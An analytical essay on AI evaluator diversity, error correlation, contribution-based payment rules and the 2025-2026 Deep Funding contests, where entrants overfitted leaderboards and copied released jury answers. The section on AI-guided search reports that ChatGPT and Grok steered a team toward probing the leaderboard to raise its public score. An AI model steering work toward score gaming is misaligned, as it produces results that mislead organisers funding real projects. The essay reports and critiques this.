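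Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which the two groups differed less. Each solver used its own sequence of three step sizes to search a ring of 2,000 positions with random values between 0 and 100. Random groups of ten reached an average value of about 94.5, and groups of the ten best solvers reached about 92.6.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. The "best" group consists of copies of one solver, and the theorem assumes both that this solver gets stuck and that the random group contains whoever is needed to continue. She argued that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about, rather than the benefits of diversity.

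Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that random selection works in the model because it produces groups with varied methods. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found a more important limit. When neighbouring positions have completely unrelated values, doing well on one problem teaches a solver little that helps with the next. On smoother problems, skill carries over, and groups of the best individuals can win.

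Thompson is right that the theorem gives no general reason to prefer diverse evaluators to accurate ones, though it does show why ten copies of the best model may be a poor team. But its relay requires the group to recognise a better solution when a member finds one, and evaluators who vote or average usually can't. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), on 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Diversity helps more where someone can check the answers, as with a mathematical proof, than where the group has only its members' opinions.

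### How contests create apparent diversity

Contestants have good reasons to submit similar entries. Most developers of AI evaluators start from one of a few leading models, because training their own would cost far more than the prize. On Kaggle, contestants can publish their code as notebooks, which others may copy and adapt ("fork"). Starting from the best public notebook makes sense for each contestant, but it fills the contest with variations on one method.

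Suppose 100 entrants use five public notebooks, with 20 entrants on each. Errors have a correlation of 0.9 between entrants who share a notebook and 0.3 between entrants who don't. The average correlation is then 0.415, and the 100 entrants count as 2.38 independent evaluators. Five entrants, one from each notebook, would count as 2.27, so the other 95 add almost nothing to the combined answer.

Shared data has a similar effect. If all entrants train on the same past verdicts, they can learn the same accidental patterns, and if they all search the same news, they will miss the same unreported facts. A public leaderboard can also push them toward the same mistake, as with the inflated sales forecasts in the M5 contest.

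Several agents built on one model may differ only in their roles. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) arranged copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in five ways and had each arrangement forecast 100 Polymarket questions. No two arrangements differed significantly in accuracy after correction for multiple comparisons. A test of only 100 questions could have missed real differences, but the result gives an organiser no reason to count five such teams as five separate opinions.

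### Testing for real diversity

Once questions have resolved, an organiser can look for shared errors by subtracting each evaluator's verdicts from the answers and correlating the differences between evaluators. For forecasts of uncertain events, it is better to compare verdicts with a more accurate forecast, such as a professional panel's, than with the outcomes, because surprising outcomes can make the evaluators' errors look correlated. The estimate needs a few hundred questions. Even with 400 pairs, Hossain and colleagues could place the correlation among the three leading models only between 0.42 and 0.68, which corresponds to an effective number from 1.63 down to 1.27.

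The organiser should also count questions rather than votes when comparing systems. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but much less evidence than 1,000 independent votes would provide. Hossain and colleagues found that, on one type of question, treating the votes as independent produced a statistically significant difference between two systems in 28 per cent of samples where a test that counted pairs found none.

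Removing an evaluator and rescoring the group measures what that evaluator adds. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five AI forecasters, with at most three from any one, on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. The best team used two forecasts from a specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. For each member, they then found the best team without it. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the best score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always saying 50 per cent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points. Grok 4 was the third most accurate on its own, but its forecasts were less like the others'.

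Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the teams on the same 113 questions and gave no margins of error, so the exact figures are uncertain. The test can also undervalue evaluators that resemble one another. If GPT-5 and Gemini can replace each other, removing either does no harm, but removing both might do a lot. An organiser should therefore also test removing whole groups of similar evaluators. Removing an evaluator sometimes raises accuracy, as it did for six of the judges in Kohli's panel when Kohli removed them one at a time.

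A combined answer should also beat a single strong model, or the organiser could save money by using that model alone. The organiser has to choose that model on earlier questions, because whichever of 15 models scores best on the test questions owes part of its score to luck. Chen found that on tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beat the best single one. But diversity helps when members are equally capable. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares the majority votes of 200 groups chosen for diversity with those of equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, often about one fewer per 100 questions, although they also left more questions unanswered on the hardest benchmark.

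Another test detects shared errors without verdicts on which claims are true. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The frequency of such cases gives a minimum for the rate of shared error. The test misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a low result doesn't show that their errors are independent.

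### Paying for difference

If an organiser pays only for accuracy, an evaluator that resembles all the others can earn as much as one that knows something new. Numerai, a hedge fund that builds its trading model from outsiders' predictions about shares, tries to correct this. Entrants stake a cryptocurrency on their predictions. Numerai combines the predictions and pays partly for each entrant's contribution beyond the combined model. It removes the part of the entrant's predictions that the combined model already explains, then measures how well the remainder matches the shares' later performance. In simplified form, the contribution is

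(correlation with returns) − (correlation with the combined model) × (combined model's correlation with returns)

In January 2024, Numerai adopted a rule that multiplied an entrant's own correlation with returns by 0.5 and the entrant's contribution by 2. The table shows the results of that rule when the combined model's correlation with returns is 0.03, which is plausible because useful predictions in this field are only slightly better than chance.

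| Entrant | Correlation with returns | Correlation with combined model | Contribution | Payment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the combined model | 0.030 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Accurate but familiar | 0.028 | 0.95 | −0.0005 | 0.013 |
| Less accurate but different | 0.015 | 0.20 | 0.009 | 0.0255 |
| Random numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The different entrant earns about twice as much as the familiar one, even though it is much less accurate on its own. An entrant that submits random numbers is even more unusual but earns nothing on average, so the rule rewards useful information, not difference alone.

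That holds only if entrants can lose money as well as gain it. With 5,000 unrelated shares, luck typically moves a random entry's contribution up or down by about 0.014 in one round, more than the useful entrant's true contribution of 0.009. If the organiser paid for positive contributions and ignored negative ones, random numbers would earn about half as much as the useful predictions. Stakes prevent this because entrants lose part of their stake when they score below zero. A prize for the highest contribution in a single round would again favour unusual entries that got lucky.

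Buterin's rule divides the prize by each submission's share of the blend that fits the jury best. For two submissions whose errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of ρ, the second one's best share is

(s₁² − ρs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

or zero if that is negative. Suppose the first submission's errors have a standard deviation of 1. A second submission with a standard deviation of 1.25 and a correlation of 0.8 gets nothing. One with larger errors, at 1.5, but a correlation of only 0.2, gets 26 per cent of the prize, and the blend's squared error is 18 per cent lower than the first submission's alone. Krogh and Vedelsby noted that a member can be "so correlated with the rest" that its best weight is zero.

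These weights reward useful information if the organiser calculates them from enough answers, but can reward noise if there are too few. Suppose an entrant takes a public model's answers, adds random noise as large as the model's errors, and competes against the unaltered version. The noisy entry deserves no weight. But if the organiser fits the blend to 100 independent jury comparisons, the noise will by chance offset some of the model's errors about half the time, and the entry will receive about 4 per cent of the prize on average. Twenty such entries, each with different noise, would together take most of the prize. With 10,000 comparisons, a single entry's average share falls to 0.4 per cent.

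An organiser with a small jury can fit the blend on some of the jury's answers and pay for each submission's contribution on the rest. The noise would, on average, make the blend worse on those remaining answers, while a submission with real information would still improve it. However, splitting the answers leaves fewer for each calculation.

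## The Deep Funding contests of 2025 and 2026

Deep Funding is the closest anyone has come to running Buterin's proposal. Models compete to predict how a jury of Ethereum experts would divide credit among open-source software projects, and the predictions decide how much money each project gets.

In an earlier, simpler contest in spring 2025, Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, asked model builders to predict how much money each project would receive in its 23rd grants round, GG23. The organisers scored the predictions against the actual payments, so they needed no jury. They hoped that a large gap between prediction and result would reveal manipulation, and that the winning models could later assess new projects. According to *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, entrants had only 36 hours between the end of applications and the start of donations. Live Bitcoin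 News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win* reports that the organisers wanted to allow a week next time and also proposed a prediction market on the same question.

### The 2025 jury

The 2025 Deep Funding contest covered 45 projects. Jurors compared two at a time, saying which was more valuable to Ethereum and by what multiple. Entrants used Pond, a site for machine-learning contests, to submit a weight for every project, and Pond scored the weights with the squared log-ratio penalty from Buterin's essay. *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, the contest's opening post, offered $30,000 in prizes and another $20,000 to people who improved the design.

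The jury produced about 650 comparisons in nine months. *Lessons from Building Verdict* (Niemerg, 2026) found that the jury's 45 members disagreed about which project should rank higher 40 per cent of the time. If every pair has a right answer and jurors err independently, that rate implies each juror is right about 72 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement may instead reflect different views of what Ethereum needs, in which case there is no single right answer.

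Jurors were worse at judging how much more valuable one project was than another. Their median multiplier was 5, but the median ratio was only 1.8 in the weights that best fit all their answers. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Combined with the other verdicts, this rating gave Solidity about a quarter of all the funding, and the jury's software could not show the juror this effect.

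Because the penalty is squared, extreme votes have a large effect on the score. If a submission estimates a ratio at 1.8 and the juror says 5, the penalty is about 1.04. If it estimates 5 and the juror says 999, the penalty is about 28, so that one vote counts as much as about 27 ordinary ones.

In *Deepfunding Ethereum Challenge*, Gasquez analysed the 407 comparisons that entrants could see. These covered fewer than a third of the possible pairs, and of the 321 pairs covered, 252 had only one juror each. Gasquez removed each juror in turn and recalculated the weights. Removing the most influential juror, who had made 17 comparisons (4 per cent of the data), changed the weights by 34 per cent on average. Removing the next most influential, who had made 23, changed them by 5 per cent.

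### What the 2025 leaderboard rewarded

Gasquez also entered the contest, with a panel of nine language models that could search the web and look at the projects' code. The panel made 612 comparisons, which Gasquez turned into weights the same way as the jury's. This entry led the public leaderboard most of the time without using any of the jury's verdicts, and adding them did not improve its score. This is the most encouraging result of the 2025 contest, because the panel could not have been fitted to verdicts it never used. But Gasquez saw its public scores while deciding what to submit, and expected the private answers to change the ranking a great deal.

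Other entrants ignored the projects and looked for the weights that best fitted the released verdicts. In *A First-Principles Approach via Direct Optimization*, duemelin did this for 374 comparisons and got an average penalty of 4.22. No other weights fit those comparisons better, yet the weights duemelin found typically miss the jurors' ratios by a factor of almost eight.

A team that joined five hours before the deadline tried a similar fit. By then the organisers had released the answers behind the public leaderboard, and the team used those too. Its entry went straight to first place. The team knew it had overfitted and was surprised that nobody else seemed to have tried it. One of the contest's reviewers later wrote that the entry "didn't achieve great results".

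kwachunling's entry also did poorly on the private holdout. It was a neural network trained on a network of the projects, linked by the jurors' comparisons. The model reached the top ten of the provisional ranking but earned no points in the final one, and kwachunling concluded that it had overfitted.

The team also found that the organisers had not split each juror's comparisons equally between the training data, the public leaderboard and the private holdout, as they had promised. One juror had eight comparisons in the training data and two in the test data, while another's were split about evenly. An uneven split can change who wins when some jurors are as influential as the one Gasquez identified.

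A team called Omniacs created dummy accounts and admitted to overfitting to the leaderboard. A reviewer thought these experiments had not directly helped the team's score. The organisers still gave Omniacs one of five $2,000 prizes for write-ups, which they awarded mainly for insight. Paying entrants to explain how they gamed a contest is a cheap way to find its weaknesses, and much of what is known about Deep Funding's faults comes from these write-ups.

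### The larger round of 2026

The 2026 round, part of Gitcoin's GG24, had $350,000 to distribute among 98 projects and their dependencies, the software they rely on. According to the organisers' update, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, 44 of the projects came from the earlier contest. The winning model from 2025 picked 80 more from a list of 201, and the organisers kept 53 of these after removing projects that were inactive or outside the round's scope. They then added Deep Funding's own software.

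Three predictions determine each payment. If a project has a weight of 0.1, it receives $35,000. If its originality, the share of the credit that belongs to its own work, is 80 per cent, it keeps $28,000. Its dependencies divide the other $7,000 according to their weights. Pond ran a contest for each prediction, and traders could bet on the same three questions on Seer, a prediction-market platform.

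Anyone with a registered Ethereum name could act as a juror, but a committee of three decided which verdicts to accept. All three helped to run or advise the round. The committee is a reasonable defence against careless or dishonest jurors, but it gives its members power over the resolver, and one of them operates the round whose software is on the list.

Opening the jury to everyone did not make it larger. Niemerg reports that Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation publicised the new jury software, but only about 20 people answered all the questions in the first three months. Most of the data came from people the organisers had contacted personally.

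### AI assistants that searched the leaderboard

Omniacs.DAO returned in 2026 with subscriptions to ChatGPT and Grok. In *Using AI-Guided Search in Deep Funding Level III*, the team reports that when it discussed the contest's structure with the two assistants, both favoured changing the weights a little at a time and using the leaderboard to decide what to change next. The team summarised this as "it wanted to leaderboard hack a bit, and we didn't stop it".

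In the contest on the 98 projects, the search began with a loss of 0.3626. The loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the submitted weights and the jury's. Credit given to the wrong project counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra, so a loss of 0.3626 means about 18 per cent of the credit went to the wrong projects.

The biggest improvement began by accident, when a file with its last weights missing, which the scoring treated as zeros, did surprisingly well. The team then deliberately left out about 29 projects, and the loss fell to 0.3275. Raising the weights of eight language and security projects by 20 per cent lowered it to 0.3263. In its write-up, the team took this as evidence that the jury dislikes spreading credit over minor projects. But the assistants had found only that the public score improved, and the resulting entry would pay nothing to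 more than a quarter of the projects.

The originality contest was easier to exploit. Omniacs submitted all zeros, all ones, all halves and several simple patterns, and the scores "quickly exposed the back end scoring formula". This is the same weakness as in the earlier calculation with constant answers. The team then took the top score by giving every project an originality of 0.76. That entry contains no information about how the projects differ, which the contest was meant to measure.

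### A public score based on three projects

The dependency contest called for 3,677 weights across 83 projects, but its public score used only three projects: Prysm, Hardhat and Checkpointz. An entrant called Ash made more than 50 submissions in about a month without getting a score much below 0.27. The organisers then released the jury's weights for those three projects, and Ash found that the leaderboard score was the total error on them divided by three.

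Ash used the released weights to tune a general model based on 22 features, including how many files in a project's code used each dependency. This model scored 0.3600. For the next version, Ash studied where the model had gone wrong on the three projects and wrote detailed prompts for a language model. The score fell to 0.0753.

The language model contributed less to this improvement than the scores suggest. The prompt for Prysm told it to give about 0.20 to each of three named dependencies and about 0.0002 to another, the same values the jury had given. The new version used the general model's predictions unchanged for the other 80 projects, so the public score improved almost fivefold with no change to 96 per cent of the projects.

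Other entries show how much the score depended on access to the answers. Before the release, James adjusted the organisers' starting weights with a formula that favoured widely used and popular dependencies, and led the leaderboard for several days. After the release, Anas, in *Deep Funding Level III*, copied the released weights for the three projects and estimated the rest. Another entrant trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on the 162 released weights.

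| Dependency entry | Use of the released answers | Public score |
|---|---|---|
| Ash's general model | Tuned 22 features on them | 0.3600 |
| James's adjusted weights | None, submitted before the release | 0.1637 |
| Ash's later version | Wrote prompts after studying them | 0.0753 |
| XGBoost model | Trained on them | 0.0175 |
| Anas's entry | Copied them | Almost 0 |

The XGBoost entrant's own tests are a better guide to how the model would do elsewhere. When the test weights came from projects that also appeared in the training data, the average error per weight was 0.0029. When the model had to predict a project it had not seen, the error was 0.0151, about five times larger, though this estimate comes from only three projects.

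James complained that the organisers had extended the deadline and published the hidden answers just before the contest was due to close, so anyone could get a perfect score. Releasing some of the jury's verdicts is useful because entrants need examples, but the organisers were wrong to keep ranking entries on verdicts that everyone could copy.

### Copying half of the answers

The same thing happened in the contest on the 98 projects. On 3 June 2026 the organisers released the jury's weights for 50 of them. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, the thread where entrants described their methods, Achankun reports that three months of work had reduced the error from 0.4297 to 0.2555. Copying the 50 released weights reduced it to about 0.00000000005 and put Achankun first.

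Achankun's entry gave each of the other 48 projects a weight of about 0.00000000005. If the organisers used it to distribute the $350,000, those 48 projects would share less than a cent. The third-place entrant, wizofoz09, also kept the 50 released weights in proportion, but used a model to estimate the rest. The two entries had almost the same public score.

Ash submitted three final versions, which gave between 19 and 25 per cent of the total weight to 39 projects that appeared in none of the released comparisons. Ash trusted one version most and kept the others in case that version's assumptions were wrong. Submitting several versions is sensible in a contest that rewards the best of several entries, but it also lets entrants improve their chances without learning more about the projects.

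The private holdout should separate these entries. The contest on the 98 projects closed on 19 June, and entrants were still waiting for the final ranking when they wrote about their methods. The organisers do not appear to have published that ranking or the results of the 2026 market by early December. The large improvements on the 2026 leaderboards are therefore almost no evidence of which entry best predicts the jury.

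### Jurors who start from a model's answer

Ranking dozens of dependencies from scratch was too much work for most jurors, so Niemerg had AI models examine how each project used its dependencies and suggest weights. The project's maintainers then saw a table with those weights already filled in and changed the ones they disagreed with, typically four to seven.

Anas realised that if most jurors would edit only a few values, the suggested weights were the best available predictor of the jury's answers, and built the entry around them. In the XGBoost model, three features derived from the suggested weights accounted for 77 per cent of total feature importance.

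Suppose the table suggests 10 per cent for a dependency. A maintainer who would have said 6 without the suggestion thinks 10 is close enough and leaves it. An evaluator that copies the table then matches the maintainer's answer exactly, while one that correctly predicted the maintainer's independent opinion is four percentage points off, so a high score would measure how well the evaluator had copied the table.

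For the three projects with released answers, Anas calculated that the suggested weights had a total error of 1.037, or about 0.35 per project. This means that the maintainers moved about 17 per cent of the credit, so they were clearly not approving every suggestion. But the suggestions alone would have scored slightly better than Ash's general model, and nobody knows what weights the maintainers would have chosen without seeing them. Giving a blank table to a randomly chosen half of the jurors would show this.

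The comparisons between the 98 projects had a similar loop. Jurors saw an AI model's choice, its multiplier and a short explanation. Niemerg had based these suggestions on weights that Gasquez, one of the previous year's entrants, had made with language models, and had told the suggesting model to disagree with those weights less than 10 per cent of the time. The weights also guided the wording of the project summaries, so even the background information reflected a model's estimate of each project's rank. Jurors liked the summaries, which helped them with unfamiliar projects.

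The suggested dependency weights also served as the market's starting prices. If few people traded and jurors made few changes, the prices, the verdicts and the leading entries would all agree because they came from the same source.

### From prizes to staked money

During the 2025 contest, the organisers explained why they were moving to a market. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta argue in *Deep Funding* that prizes encourage people to submit many models and collect on whichever does best. In a market, each additional prediction needs its own stake. Traders can also specialise in projects they know instead of assigning a weight to every project. The organisers expected a recurring market to need less maintenance than a series of contests and to keep the weights up to date.

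They also hoped that the market would correct the jury's bias. If the jurors' identities stay secret and traders know nothing about their bias, a trader's best guess at the verdict is the credit each project deserves. This argument fails once traders can study earlier verdicts. The organisers published 628 comparisons from the 2025 jury, and in 2026 Ash worked out that jurors gave less credit to dependencies with commercial backing or from the same organisation as the project. A trader who knows this can profit by predicting the same discounts, whether or not they are fair. To reduce the influence of extreme multipliers, the market uses Huber loss, which grows in proportion to large errors instead of with their square.

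The organisers tested the market alongside the 2025 contest. Traders staked more than $10,000, and the jury's comparisons settled the bets. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three lost a little. The organisers provided about $44,000 of liquidity so that people could trade without waiting for a partner, and got about $38,000 back.

The organisers describe the missing $6,000 as the price of the information. This assumes that the final prices matched the jury better than the starting prices did, but the organisers have not reported a comparison. Five of the ten traders made a profit, which might also happen if all of them were guessing.

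Subsidies bring back some of the incentives that staking was meant to remove, because they reward risk-taking as a prize for first place does. In 2026 the organisers offered to let subsidised traders keep any profit and, if they lost money, return only what was left. A trader who bet a $200 credit on an even chance of doubling it or losing it all would gain $200 half the time and lose none of their own money otherwise. That is an expected gain of $100 without knowing anything about the projects.

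Projects can also gain from manipulating the market, because its prices determine how the money is distributed. Raising a project's weight by one percentage point brings it and its dependencies another $3,500. The organisers reply that a project that overpays for its own tokens will lose money to better-informed traders when the jury's verdict arrives. That risk deters manipulation if those traders have enough at stake, but all the trades placed at the time of the organisers' update came to about $1,500. A project that keeps 80 per cent of the extra $3,500 would still gain if it lost less than $2,800 on the bet. Gitcoin therefore allows a juror's judgement to replace the market's weight where it suspects manipulation or sees high volatility.

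A project's funding also depends partly on how much money the organisers put into the market as liquidity. They found that trades hardly move prices when there is too much liquidity, and that prices swing wildly when there is too little.

The market was due to settle only after Gitcoin's next grants round, when the organisers planned to publish the verdicts. If they settle it with the verdicts they released to the contest in June, traders will have had months to buy projects whose weights they already knew.

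### The small jury and the design

A larger jury would fix several of these faults. One juror's 17 comparisons could no longer move the weights by a third, and a private holdout would contain enough answers to rank entries reliably. If individual jurors are right 72 per cent of the time and err independently, a majority of three is right 81 per cent of the time and a majority of nine is right 93 per cent of the time. But collecting nine verdicts on each of the 321 pairs in Gasquez's data would take about 2,900 comparisons, more than four times what the 2025 jury produced in nine months.

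Adding jurors would not fix a bias that they share, such as exaggerating multipliers or accepting a suggested weight that seems close enough. It also would not have stopped entrants from copying the released weights, since the organisers would have released those anyway. These faults come from the design, and most are easy to fix. The organisers could rank entries only on verdicts that they have never released or used for a public score, and collect jurors' answers before showing them any suggestions.

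The remaining difficulty is finding jurors. Niemerg proposes paying a project only if someone connected with it answers the jury's questions. This would bring in people who know the software well, but each would judge projects competing with their own for the $350,000.
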